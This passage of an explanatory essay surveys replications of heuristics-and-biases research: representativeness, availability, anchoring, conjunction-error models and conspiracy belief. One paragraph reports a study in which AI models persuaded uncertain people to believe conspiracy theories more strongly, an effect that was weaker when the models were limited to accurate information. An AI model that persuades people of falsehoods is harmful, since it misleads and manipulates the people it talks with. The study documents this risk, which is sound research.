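This criticism matters less for explaining false beliefs, where the implausible theories are the relevant ones, than for the hypothesis that conspiracy theories appeal to people because they resemble typical plots. Poor reasoners who accept implausible claims of every kind would produce the same correlations even if the resemblance had no effect. Researchers could test this alternative explanation by checking whether conjunction errors still predict conspiracy belief after controlling for belief in other implausible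 claims.

### Changing beliefs with evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to discuss a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. If believers reasoned badly, or believed mainly for emotional reasons, the evidence should have had little effect.

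In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and the journal began to check this. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

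The original team, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, has since repeated the effect too. Their *Just the Facts* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 believers that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Each participant described a theory and the reasons for believing it, and an AI model restated the belief in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

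| Version | Experiment | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 1 | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 1 | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 1 | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 1 | 132 | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 1 | 129 | 3.8 |
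| Standard conversation | 2 | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 2 | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 2 | 203 | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and arguments greatly weakened the effect. The experiments could have missed smaller contributions from the other features, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. Belief also fell by 8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world. Most participants remained believers, however. Of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 16.5% thought it more likely false after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23% did in the second.

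These results count against the idea that believers cannot weigh evidence, but they do not test the conjunction fallacy. The AI gave people facts about their own theory and did not teach them probability, and nobody measured their conjunction errors. Someone who believed a theory because it made a good story could also drop it after learning that part of the story was false.

When the AI had to argue without facts, it used far more anecdotes and metaphors, and these persuaded people much less than evidence did. This does not show whether a better story could replace a conspiracy theory, because an anecdote is not a rival account of the same event.

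The same team has also made people believe conspiracy theories more strongly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and had AI models argue for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in either direction. A later correction reversed the increase, and models instructed to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting the theories. Some people may therefore believe a conspiracy theory because they have heard persuasive arguments for it and no good answer to them. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure what people have heard about the theory as well as how they reason.

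## Repeating the original experiments, 1998–2026

Researchers explain belief in false headlines and conspiracy theories using mental shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman studied in the early 1970s, often in experiments on a class or two of students. For decades, few psychologists checked these experiments. By 1998, almost every cognitive psychology textbook cited the study of letter positions, but the only published attempt to repeat it was a one-page article. Nobody directly repeated the experiments in the 1972 paper on representativeness for about fifty years.

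Repeating an experiment can show that people still give the same answers. Researchers need a different experiment to show that the proposed shortcut produces those answers, and evidence from real decisions to show that people also make the error outside a questionnaire. The letter study, for example, replicates well, but its explanation is in doubt.

### Samples, hospitals and birth orders

In a preregistered experiment, 623 people recruited online answered nine problems from the 1972 paper, and eight of the nine gave the original result. Most of the original participants were Israeli teenagers answering in class, so these errors do not depend on one age group, country or decade.

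A related error recurred in the first "Many Labs" project. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reported repeating 13 effects in 36 samples, with 6,344 people in total. In one experiment, people read about a gambler who had just rolled three dice. Those who read that all three came up six thought the gambler had been rolling for longer than did those who read about two sixes and a three, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A single roll gives no information about how many came before it, but people seem to think that an unusual result needs a long run to produce it.

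The cause of these answers is less certain, even for the best-known problem in the 1972 paper. Students were told that 72 families had the birth order GBGBBG and estimated how many had BGBBBB. The question uses the typical-looking order as the reference point. When people describe a town by comparing it with another, they usually pick a better-known one, so students may have taken the wording as a hint that BGBBBB was rarer.

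In *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022) confirmed in three experiments with 1,136 participants that people infer how common each birth order is from the direction of the comparison. Since the original problem always compared the odd-looking order with the typical one, it cannot show how much of the error comes from resemblance. This objection does not apply to the hospital problem, which treats its two hospitals alike.

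Scientists also get the hospital problem wrong. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* reports the answers of 44 scientists to the version about days when more than 60% of the babies born were boys.

| Answer | Students, 1972 (50 people) | Scientists (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hospital | 24% | 7% |
| Smaller hospital (correct) | 20% | 41% |
| About the same | 56% | 52% |

The scientists gave the correct answer about twice as often as the students, but the samples were small. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* calculates that its study had only a 52% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The two groups hardly differed in the share who thought the hospitals would be about the same. If scientific training helps, it seems to help people who would otherwise have chosen the larger hospital.

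People may know that large samples are valuable and still fail to apply that knowledge. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote that "even the stupidest man knows" their value by instinct, in a passage that *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* quotes. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* describes an attempt to train 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science. They watched samples of data points grow and judged whether two samples came from the same population. They improved, and 38% said they had learned to wait for more data. But their scores on a quiz about sample size, for which they could earn bonuses, were no better after the training than before. Only two people got more than four of the six relevant questions right, and a fifth of the participants got none.

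Some of these errors also appear outside experiments, when people bet their own money. In 1993 the economists Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook reported that betting on a number in Maryland's daily lottery fell sharply just after that number won and took several months to recover. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, though it cost the players nothing because every number had the same chance of winning the same fixed prize.

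### Two repeats without results

No one has yet fully repeated the experiments in the other two early papers on representativeness, from 1971 and 1973. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong who also worked on the 2021 repeat of the Linda study, has planned repeats of both with colleagues as registered reports. Reviewers of a registered report approve the methods before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result cannot stop publication.

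The psychologist Moin Syed handled the review of Hong and Feldman's repeat of the 1971 study. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers"?*, calls the original article "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings. Hong and Feldman plan to put its questions to members of the public, using simpler words and varying the sample sizes in the questions. If the public makes the same errors, the belief in small samples is general. If it doesn't, the original finding about psychologists could still be true.

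One reviewer thought the question about children's IQs was a weak test. With a sample of 50, the right answer is 101 and the tempting answer is 100, so people who make the mistake are off by only one point. With a sample of ten, the right answer would be 105, and the mistake would be easier to detect.

The repeat of the 1973 paper is more ambitious. Rahal's *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited* (2024) describes Chan and Feldman's plan to give 800 people all of the paper's first seven studies, including Tom W. and the engineers and lawyers. The reviewer Naseem Dillman-Hasso objected that practice on one problem could change people's answers to the next. People who take online surveys are also already experienced, and in one of Dillman-Hasso's samples the median participant had completed 1,719 earlier studies. Another reviewer, Peter White, suggested a separate analysis of the study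 each person saw first. Without it, weaker results could mean either that the 1973 paper overstated its effects or that the participants had learned to spot such puzzles.

Reviewers approved the plan for the 1971 paper in June 2023 and the plan for the 1973 paper in May 2024, but neither team appears to have published results. For now, the best evidence on the 1973 paper comes from the experiments on engineers and lawyers, in which people gave base rates some weight but too little.

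### Letters in the first and third place

The letter study is the only part of the 1973 paper on availability with a large modern repeat. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) included it among ten effects used to test whether results change over the academic semester. Only some of the ten recurred, including the letter study. Among 2,902 people, the average judgment leaned toward the first position by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.54). If people's scores followed a bell curve, about 69% would have leaned toward the first position, which matches the 69% who chose it for most of the letters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

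In 1998 the psychologist Peter Sedlmeier, with Hertwig and Gigerenzer, asked about a wider range of letters. They worked out what people would answer if they went by how many words they could think of, or by how quickly a word came to mind. People's judgments matched neither version of availability. The judgments followed the true ranking of the letters, but people overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones.

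The two results are compatible, because people can rank letters correctly and still be wrong about which position is more common for some of them. The rescaling formula from the research on minority groups shows how. Suppose people expect a typical letter to be three times as common in first place as in third, and give their own impression of a particular letter a weight of only 0.25. K is half as common in first place as in third, so their estimate of its ratio would be 0.5^0.25 × 3^0.75, or about 1.9, close to the 1973 median answer of 2. For a letter that is six times as common in first place, the estimate would be about 3.6. People would correctly rank this letter above K, but wrongly think that K is more common in first place than in third.

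The figures of 3 and 0.25 are only illustrations. The explanation works only if people expect most letters to be more common in the first position than in the third. If they moved their estimates toward an even split instead, they would still correctly judge K to be more common in the third position. The expectation is plausible because most consonants are more common in the first position, and the five in the study are exceptions.

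The letter study is therefore poor evidence that availability causes the error. The large replication of the assertiveness experiment that Replication Index describes also failed, and people's estimates of causes of death do not follow the news as closely as the availability account predicts.

### Anchoring in large samples

Of the three heuristics, anchoring produces the largest effects in repeated experiments. Klein and colleagues included four anchoring questions in their project. In one, some people read that the distance from San Francisco to New York is longer than 1,500 miles and others that it is shorter than 6,000 miles, and both groups then estimated it. The other questions were about the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. In the original 1995 experiment, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor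 groups differed by 0.93 standard deviations. In the repeat, the differences for the four questions ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations.

These results are less damning than they look. People don't usually mention that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet unless there is some doubt about it, so a reader who knows little about mountains might take the number as a hint about its height. Participants may have read information into the anchors, as they did into the birth-order question. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel of fortune.

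The broadest evidence on anchoring comes from Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which collected 2,601 results. In the 1,280 that compared high anchors with low ones, the average difference was 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person given a high anchor made a higher estimate than about 80% of those given a low one. The effect stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for unpublished studies.

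Results vary widely around this average, and about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Anchoring is weak or absent with incidental anchors, which are numbers, such as the one on an athlete's shirt, that people see but never compare with the thing they are estimating. Replication Index reports that unsuccessful studies of incidental anchors have often gone unpublished, and describes sales data on 1,477 cars in which the effect was only about 0.2 standard deviations. That anchor was related to the price and visible to the buyer, so an unrelated number should have even less effect.

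The studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment that varied several features, with 1,968 people and anchors that the experimenters supplied.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on anchoring |
|---|---|
| People do a second mental task at the same time | Stronger |
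| The anchor is more extreme | Stronger |
| The anchor says less about the true answer | Weaker |
| People get help to resist the anchor | Weaker |
| The anchor is a precise number and not a round one | Little or none |
| People learn whether the answer lies above or below the anchor | Little or none |
| People can earn money for accuracy | Little or none |
| The anchor and the estimate are on separate pages | Little or none |

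The third row supports the suspicion that people treat many anchors as information. If they do, part of the average effect of 0.825 is reasonable behaviour, not bias. The sixth row conflicts with the experiment by Simmons and colleagues, in which learning the direction removed about a third of the anchor's influence. The finding about a second mental task fits the view that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, though Röseler and colleagues found that hurrying people made no difference.

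### Anchors on prices

Most anchoring experiments ask people to estimate facts they have no reason to care about, and an anchor might matter less when people spend their own money. In 2003 the economist Dan Ariely and two colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy items such as wine and chocolates for a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose numbers were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the item.

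Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something. They found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, smaller than in the early studies. People choosing a price can consult their budget and tastes as well as the anchor, whereas someone who has never thought about the population of Chicago has much less to go on.

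In negotiation experiments, the correlation between the opening offer and the final price is about 0.5. An opening offer, like a house's asking price, carries real information, so only part of this correlation can be bias.

### Scores for individual people

If anchoring contributes to false beliefs, people who are easily anchored should hold more of them. Researchers could test this by giving each person an anchoring score, as Brotherton and French counted each person's conjunction errors. But *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, which analyses more than 50,000 estimates, concludes that such scores are unreliable because they do not rank people in roughly the same order from one test to the next.

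The average effect can be large even though one person's susceptibility is hard to measure, because the average comes from comparing two groups and each person is in only one of them on any question. Someone who puts the Mississippi at 1,500 miles after considering an anchor of 1,200 may have been pulled toward the anchor, or may have thought all along that the river was about that long. The researcher cannot know what that person would have said without the anchor. If everyone is also about equally susceptible, differences in scores will mostly reflect what people know about rivers.

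Unreliable scores make real relationships look weak. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, if susceptibility to anchoring had a true correlation of 0.5 with belief in false statistics, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be only 0.2. In small studies, chance would then produce a scatter of positive and negative results, and the research on personality fits this pattern. Individual studies have linked anchoring to traits such as narcissism, but across studies the average relationships with personality, cognitive ability and self-control are about zero. Those averages cannot show that everyone is equally susceptible, because the scores were too unreliable to detect most differences.

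### The priming studies in Kahneman's book

Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* introduced the heuristics to a wide audience. Its fourth chapter also described research on priming, the idea that a word or image can influence people's behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous example, from 1996, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words related to old age. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a list of effects that researchers have tried to repeat, classifies the effect as reversed. The two original experiments had 30 participants each, and later attempts with 66 and 120 did not reproduce the result. In the larger attempt, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walkers with infrared sensors. People walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

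Replication Index rated the book's chapters by R-Index, which is the median power of a chapter's studies (their estimated chance of getting a significant result) minus the amount by which the share of significant results exceeds that median. If every study in a chapter was significant but the median power was only 60%, the excess is 40 points and the index is 20. Studies with 60% power should fail four times in ten, so such a chapter must be missing some failures. The priming chapter scored 19, the lowest in the book. The score is a rough guide because some chapters cite only two results, but experiments support the low score for priming. Klein and colleagues also repeated two priming studies, in which a picture of a flag was supposed to make people more conservative and a picture of money to make them more accepting of the social system, and found neither effect.

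Kahneman replied on the blog in 2017, "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies," and noted the irony that his first paper with Tversky had warned against this. He still thought that priming could affect behaviour, but said he would welcome large replications of the studies he had cited.

The original heuristics experiments also had small samples, but they tested for much larger effects. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more. Many anchoring effects are that large, but seeing a word about old age is unlikely to change people's walking speed that much. Most of the sampling problems also had correct answers, so a high error rate was informative without a comparison between groups. The assertiveness experiments had neither advantage, which makes them more like the priming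 research.

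## Rival explanations and the limits of the framework

Repeated experiments have confirmed most of the errors but have not settled what causes them. Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness still applies to any question where nobody has measured the supposed heuristic separately, because we cannot predict from the names alone which heuristic people will use or how large their errors will be.

People also make some conjunction errors where resemblance can hardly be the cause. Costello and Watts (2014) collect several examples in *Surprisingly Rational*. People make the error about imaginary aliens, of whom they know no typical member, and about pairs of unrelated people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. They also make it when they bet on future events. Experiments that guard against misreadings usually find error rates between 10% and 50%, compared with more than 80%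 for Linda, so resemblance may add to an error with a more general source.

### Written problems and experience

Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that a change in experimental methods lowered psychologists' opinion of human judgment. As evidence, they compare the experiments that Peterson and Beach reviewed in 1967 with the 30 that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973.

| Feature of the experiment | Reviewed in 1967 (163 experiments) | Kahneman and Tversky (30 experiments) |
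|---|---|---|
| Participants received feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Participants could practise | 40% | 7% |
| Participants saw real objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| The problem was about people | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |
| Participants received a payment or other reward | 37% | 33% |

Rewards hardly differed between the two groups' experiments, so they cannot explain why the researchers reached opposite conclusions. After 1974 the written format became standard. Lejarraga and Hertwig coded 604 experiments, and in most of the later ones participants read about a situation, answered a few questions and never learned whether they were right. Edwards disliked the result, writing in 1983 that he was "ashamed about my own role in starting it off" and complaining that the ideas had spread far beyond psychology without their caveats.

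Two experiments directly tested the effect of format. In 2017 Armstrong and Spaniol gave 160 adults information about screening tests for two invented diseases. The errors of those who read the statistics were about five times as large as those of people who watched a slideshow of representative patients. Schulze and Hertwig later found that adults gave the answer required by Bayes' rule 18% of the time when they read the figures and 79% of the time when they learned them from cases.

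Tversky and Kahneman could reply that these slideshows were fair samples, which everyday experience seldom provides. The Israeli flight instructors learned their false belief about praise from experience, and Gluck and Bower's participants ignored how common each disease was even though they got feedback on every patient. Lejarraga and Hertwig accept that experience has its own biases. For example, people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight in their choices, while people who read the odds tend to give them too much.

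The written format is also close to how people learn about some subjects. Most people learn about vaccine risks, crime rates and immigration mainly from words and figures, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they judged correctly. The change in method is therefore a good reason to doubt that people reason badly in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that the same errors contribute to false beliefs about public questions.

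### A simple rule that beats a complex one

Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a shortcut by how well it suits the surroundings in which people use it, an idea they call ecological rationality. Their best-known example, take-the-best, is a rule for deciding which of two things is larger, such as which of two German cities has more people. The person starts with the most reliable clue, for instance whether either city is the national capital. If one is, the person chooses it and ignores everything else. If neither is, the person checks the next most reliable clue, such as whether either city has a team in the top football league, and continues until a clue separates the two.

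In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 sets of real data, on topics from city sizes to the fertility of fish, and fitted both methods to half of the cases in each set. On those cases, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

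Regression lost its lead because it estimates a separate weight for every clue. When there are few cases, those weights partly reflect chance patterns that do not recur in new cases, and a rule that estimates less is less prone to this error.

The contest shows that ignoring information is not always a mistake. It does not justify the answers about Linda, because the conjunction rule requires no estimate from scarce data and holds in every environment. Take-the-best has the precision that Gigerenzer demanded of Tversky and Kahneman, since it specifies where a person starts, when they stop and what they choose. However, it answers only one kind of question. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, point out that in its present form it does not apply to probability judgments in general.

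### Misread memories

Costello and Watts propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes along the way. To judge how often it is frosty in Ireland, a person recalls past days and counts the frosty ones. Suppose the person misreads each remembered day with probability d, so that a frosty day sometimes counts as frost-free and the reverse. If p is the true share, then:

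average estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

If a person remembers 100 days, 10 of them frosty, and d is 0.2, they will on average correctly count 8 of the frosty days and wrongly count 18 of the other 90, for a total of 26. The formula gives the same result, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 26%. If 90 of the days had been frosty, the average estimate would be 74%. Mistakes in the two directions don't cancel out because, when an event is rare, there are many more chances to count a case wrongly than to miss one. This pattern closely resembles the rescaling that explains guesses about minority groups, but it comes from error rather than a sensible adjustment.

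Random mistakes also produce conjunction errors. If frosty, windy days are nearly as common as frosty days, the estimate for "frosty and windy" will sometimes exceed the estimate for "frosty" by chance. In the simplest version of the random-error model, this can happen at most half the time.

Either noise or a shortcut could cause a conjunction error, so Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which noise should cancel. The probability of rain plus the probability of wind equals the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. Noise adds the same amount, d, to each of the four estimates, so the two sides should still be equal on average even though each estimate is biased. In other combinations, one or two d's should remain.

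In the first experiment 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events, and in the second 66 people judged nine pairs.

| Combination of estimates | Predicted average | Actual average (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain + wind − both − at least one | 0 | 0.7 and −3.9 |
| Rain + wind without rain − wind − rain without wind | 0 | 3.8 |
| Four combinations such as rain without wind + both − rain | d | 22.5 to 26.5 |
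| Two longer combinations | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

Participants in Costello and Watts's experiments made conjunction errors in 49% of their answers in the first experiment and 46% in the second. These errors were just as common among people whose errors in estimating probabilities offset one another. Costello and Watts concluded that people follow probability theory, because a heuristic could produce offsetting errors only if the rules of probability were built into it.

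This conclusion is too strong. The lower two rows of the table add little, because they follow from the upper two by arithmetic. If the first two combinations are close to zero, the four in the third row must be nearly equal and those in the last row about twice as large, whatever process produced the answers. In 2016 the psychologists Nilsson, Juslin and Winman also objected that shortcuts can produce the balance. Suppose someone thinks that rain has a probability of 60% and frost 10%. To estimate the chance of both, they average the two figures with a weight of 0.7 on the lower one, which gives 25%. To estimate the chance of at least one, they put the 0.7 on the higher figure, which gives 45%. The two answers add up to 70%, as do 60% and 10%, but the rule violates probability theory, because rain and frost together cannot be more likely than frost.

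The same averaging rule also balances the second combination, so the table cannot distinguish averaging from noise. But if people applied the rule without mistakes, they would make a conjunction error on nearly every pair, and they made one only about half the time. Noise therefore seems to play some part under either explanation.

The size of the noise is a further difficulty. The table implies that d is about 0.25, so people would on average give a probability of 25% to something that never happens. Huang and colleagues object that nobody would do this for a flying cat made of cheese. The model also needs adjusting to fit the Linda problem, and a later version by Costello and Watts allows more misreading for combined events. For the model to reproduce the averages in the 2021 repeat, where separate groups judged the two statements, people would have to misread the combined category at least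 1.9 times as often as the single one.

Costello and Watts list base-rate neglect among the biases their model does not explain. Their most useful point for research on false beliefs is that anyone who attributes a belief to a heuristic also needs to rule out noise.

### A few imagined cases

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach the same average estimates by a different route. On their account people read their memories correctly but have only a few to go on, and sensibly hedge. They recall or imagine N cases, find that the event happened in S of them, and answer:

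estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β measures how strongly people hedge. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders whether a throw will knock down a coconut, and pictures one throw that succeeds. The share of successes is 100%, but one imagined throw doesn't justify certainty. With β equal to 1, the person estimates the chance of success as 2/3.

On average, this formula gives the same answers as misreading each memory with probability β / (N + 2β). For someone with a β of 1 and only two cases in mind, that probability is 0.25, the rate from the weather experiments. The same answers could therefore come from misread memories or from reasonable caution, and whether they count as biased depends on the standard. Hedging makes estimates for a single rare event too high on average, but it brings a person who has seen few cases closer to the truth overall, provided that β suits the world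 they live in.

The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In the noise model, a person can misread whether each day was icy and whether it was frosty. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only icy days and checks them for frost. Zhu and colleagues asked students at the University of Warwick about closely related weather descriptions, such as "icy" and "frosty", for which the models' predictions differ. The Bayesian sampler matched the average answers better, but which model better matched the spread of each person's answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people had in mind. *Comparing probabilistic accounts of probability judgments* refitted the same data, allowed for people's habit of rounding, and favoured noise in reading the cases.

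Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the sampler on a larger set of questions, with 78 probability judgments from each participant. Both earlier models imply that a person's estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average, because the pull toward 50% raises one as much as it lowers the other. The estimates systematically departed from this rule, and people tended to overestimate probabilities, which neither model predicts.

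Huang and colleagues prefer a model that takes its rules from quantum theory but does not assume that the brain works by quantum physics. The model represents a person's view of Linda as an arrow and each possible description of her as a line at some angle to it. The probability of a description is the squared cosine of the angle. Suppose the "feminist" line is 20 degrees from the arrow and the "bank teller" line is 80 degrees from it, on the same side. The probability of "bank teller" is then 3%. Someone who considers both descriptions moves to the "feminist" line first (88%) and then turns 60 degrees to the "bank teller" line (25%), so the probability of "feminist bank teller" is 0.88 × 0.25, or 22%. The conjunction is more probable than "bank teller" alone because thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to see her as a feminist bank teller.

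According to *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, a conference version of the work, this model performed best on the largest set of probability judgments collected so far. But it can shift between quantum and ordinary rules, which makes it easier to fit to any data. Three comparisons have now each favored a different model. Newer models, such as that in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), also predict how long people take to answer and how confident they feel, which gives researchers more ways to tell the explanations apart.

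### When to stop adjusting

Limited time may also make anchoring reasonable. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue that people have to weigh the consequences of a wrong answer against the time spent thinking. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change. The more probable the new value seems compared with the current one, the more likely the person is to accept it. Early changes remove most of the error, so at some point another change is not worth the time.

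Suppose an anchor is 40 units from the truth and each step of adjustment halves the remaining error. Each unit of error left at the end carries a one-point penalty. If each step also carries a one-point penalty, the total penalty is lowest after five steps, with 1.25 units of error left. If each step carries a four-point penalty, as it might for someone short of time, the total is lowest after three steps, with 5 units left. Stopping after three steps is then the better choice, even though it leaves a larger error.

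In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's. Lieder (2020) extends the argument to availability, which he also regards as a sensible use of limited time.

Other evidence is less favorable to the account of anchoring. Anchoring did not increase when Röseler and colleagues gave people less time, and in the large experiment on what strengthens or weakens anchoring, rewards for accuracy made little or no difference. Lieder and colleagues list ten findings that their model explains. These include Epley and Gilovich's findings that distraction and time pressure reduce adjustment, which later experiments have not supported well. If Epley and Gilovich's findings are false, the fact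 that the model explains them counts against it.

The model also explains more about how far people move than about where they start, and it gives no obvious reason to start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder and colleagues reply that people in ordinary conversation mention numbers because they are relevant, so starting from them is a good habit that fails in the unusual case of the wheel.

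### Representativeness as a ratio

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave representativeness an exact definition in *Stereotypes* (2016). A trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in some comparison group:

representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

In their example, 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide, a ratio of 10. For dark hair the figures are 50% and 85%, a ratio of 0.59. Red hair is therefore highly representative of the Irish, although dark hair is five times as common among them. The economists assume that traits with a high ratio come to mind first and get too much weight. In one version of the theory, they multiply each trait's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ (theta), then scale the results to add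 up to 100%.

| Hair colour | Irish | World | Ratio | Believed share of the Irish, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 23% |
| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Dark | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 28% |

If θ were zero, people would believe the true figures. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. On this theory, stereotypes exaggerate real differences. Bordalo and colleagues found this pattern in Americans' beliefs about the political views of liberals and conservatives. The theory cannot explain a stereotype about two groups that do not differ.

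Gennaioli and Shleifer had explained the Linda problem similarly in 2010. The words "bank teller" bring to mind a conventional bank teller, so people overlook the feminist ones when they judge the shorter statement. The longer statement reminds them that feminist bank tellers exist.

Random misreading raises estimates for every rare trait, whereas the ratio predicts higher estimates only for traits that are more common in the group than in the comparison group. It predicts lower estimates for traits that are less common in the group, even if those traits are rare. Researchers can calculate the ratio before anyone answers, which removes much of the vagueness, but they still have to decide which comparison group people have in mind. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can again explain almost anything.

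In *Memory and Probability* (2023), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, with John Conlon and Spencer Kwon, extended the approach to availability. In their model, a question brings to mind experiences that resemble it, and these crowd out others. People then overestimate an unlikely event when the question names it and neglect it when the question does not. This may be one reason people overestimate rare causes of death, such as botulism, in surveys that list them. The model also fits better with Pachur's finding that people rely on deaths in their own circle than with the idea that they rely on whatever the news repeats.

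### Whether some people are more biased than others

All these models describe people in general, but explanations of false beliefs often assume that some people rely on shortcuts more than others. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies that scored 58,808 participants individually on one or more of 41 biases. They collected the tests' internal consistency, which is high when the questions on a test rank people in roughly the same order. The usual standard is 0.70.

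| Bias | Internal consistency across studies | Correlation when the same people took the test again |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Availability | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Neglect of base rates | 0.46 to 0.95 | not reported |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.63 to 0.78 | not reported |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.52 to 0.76 | not reported |

Most of the scores in the review met the standard. But only 14 of the 78 studies that used several questions for a bias reported how consistent the answers were, and researchers may be more willing to publish good figures than bad ones. Only two studies tested people again later, so there is little evidence that biases are lasting traits. The review's figures for anchoring are also more favourable than those from the analysis of 50,000 estimates, which found such scores unreliable.

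Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, likewise obtained fairly reliable anchoring scores, but they were largely unrelated to intelligence, reflection or personality. Among the more reflective participants, however, the more intelligent were clearly less affected by anchors. Researchers also disagree about whether a single ability underlies the different biases. Some studies found one, while studies with a wider range of tests found several. If there are several, researchers can infer little about how easily a person is anchored from whether that person neglects base rates.

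People may also differ in how much noise their answers contain. Costello and Watts estimated each person's noise level, d, from six combinations of answers, and the six estimates agreed well (average correlation 0.79). People with a higher d made more conjunction errors (correlation 0.57). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because a high estimate for "rain and wind" raises several of the combinations and also makes a conjunction error more likely.

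*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) separates noise from bias more cleanly. It sorts people into two types by how they combined starting odds with new evidence. One type followed Bayes' rule on average but with large random errors. The other underreacted, as Edwards's participants had, but answered more steadily. The second type had the better chance of winning, so a person with no systematic error can judge worse than a biased one.

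Correlations between bias scores and false beliefs, such as those found by Brotherton and French, could come partly from noisy answers. A person who answers noisily will drift toward the middle of every scale. This leads to more conjunction errors on a test of probability and looks like stronger belief on a list of conspiracy theories that most people reject. Researchers could check for this by adding true claims that most people accept. Someone who merely answers noisily should seem to doubt these claims more than others do, while someone drawn to conspiracy theories need not.
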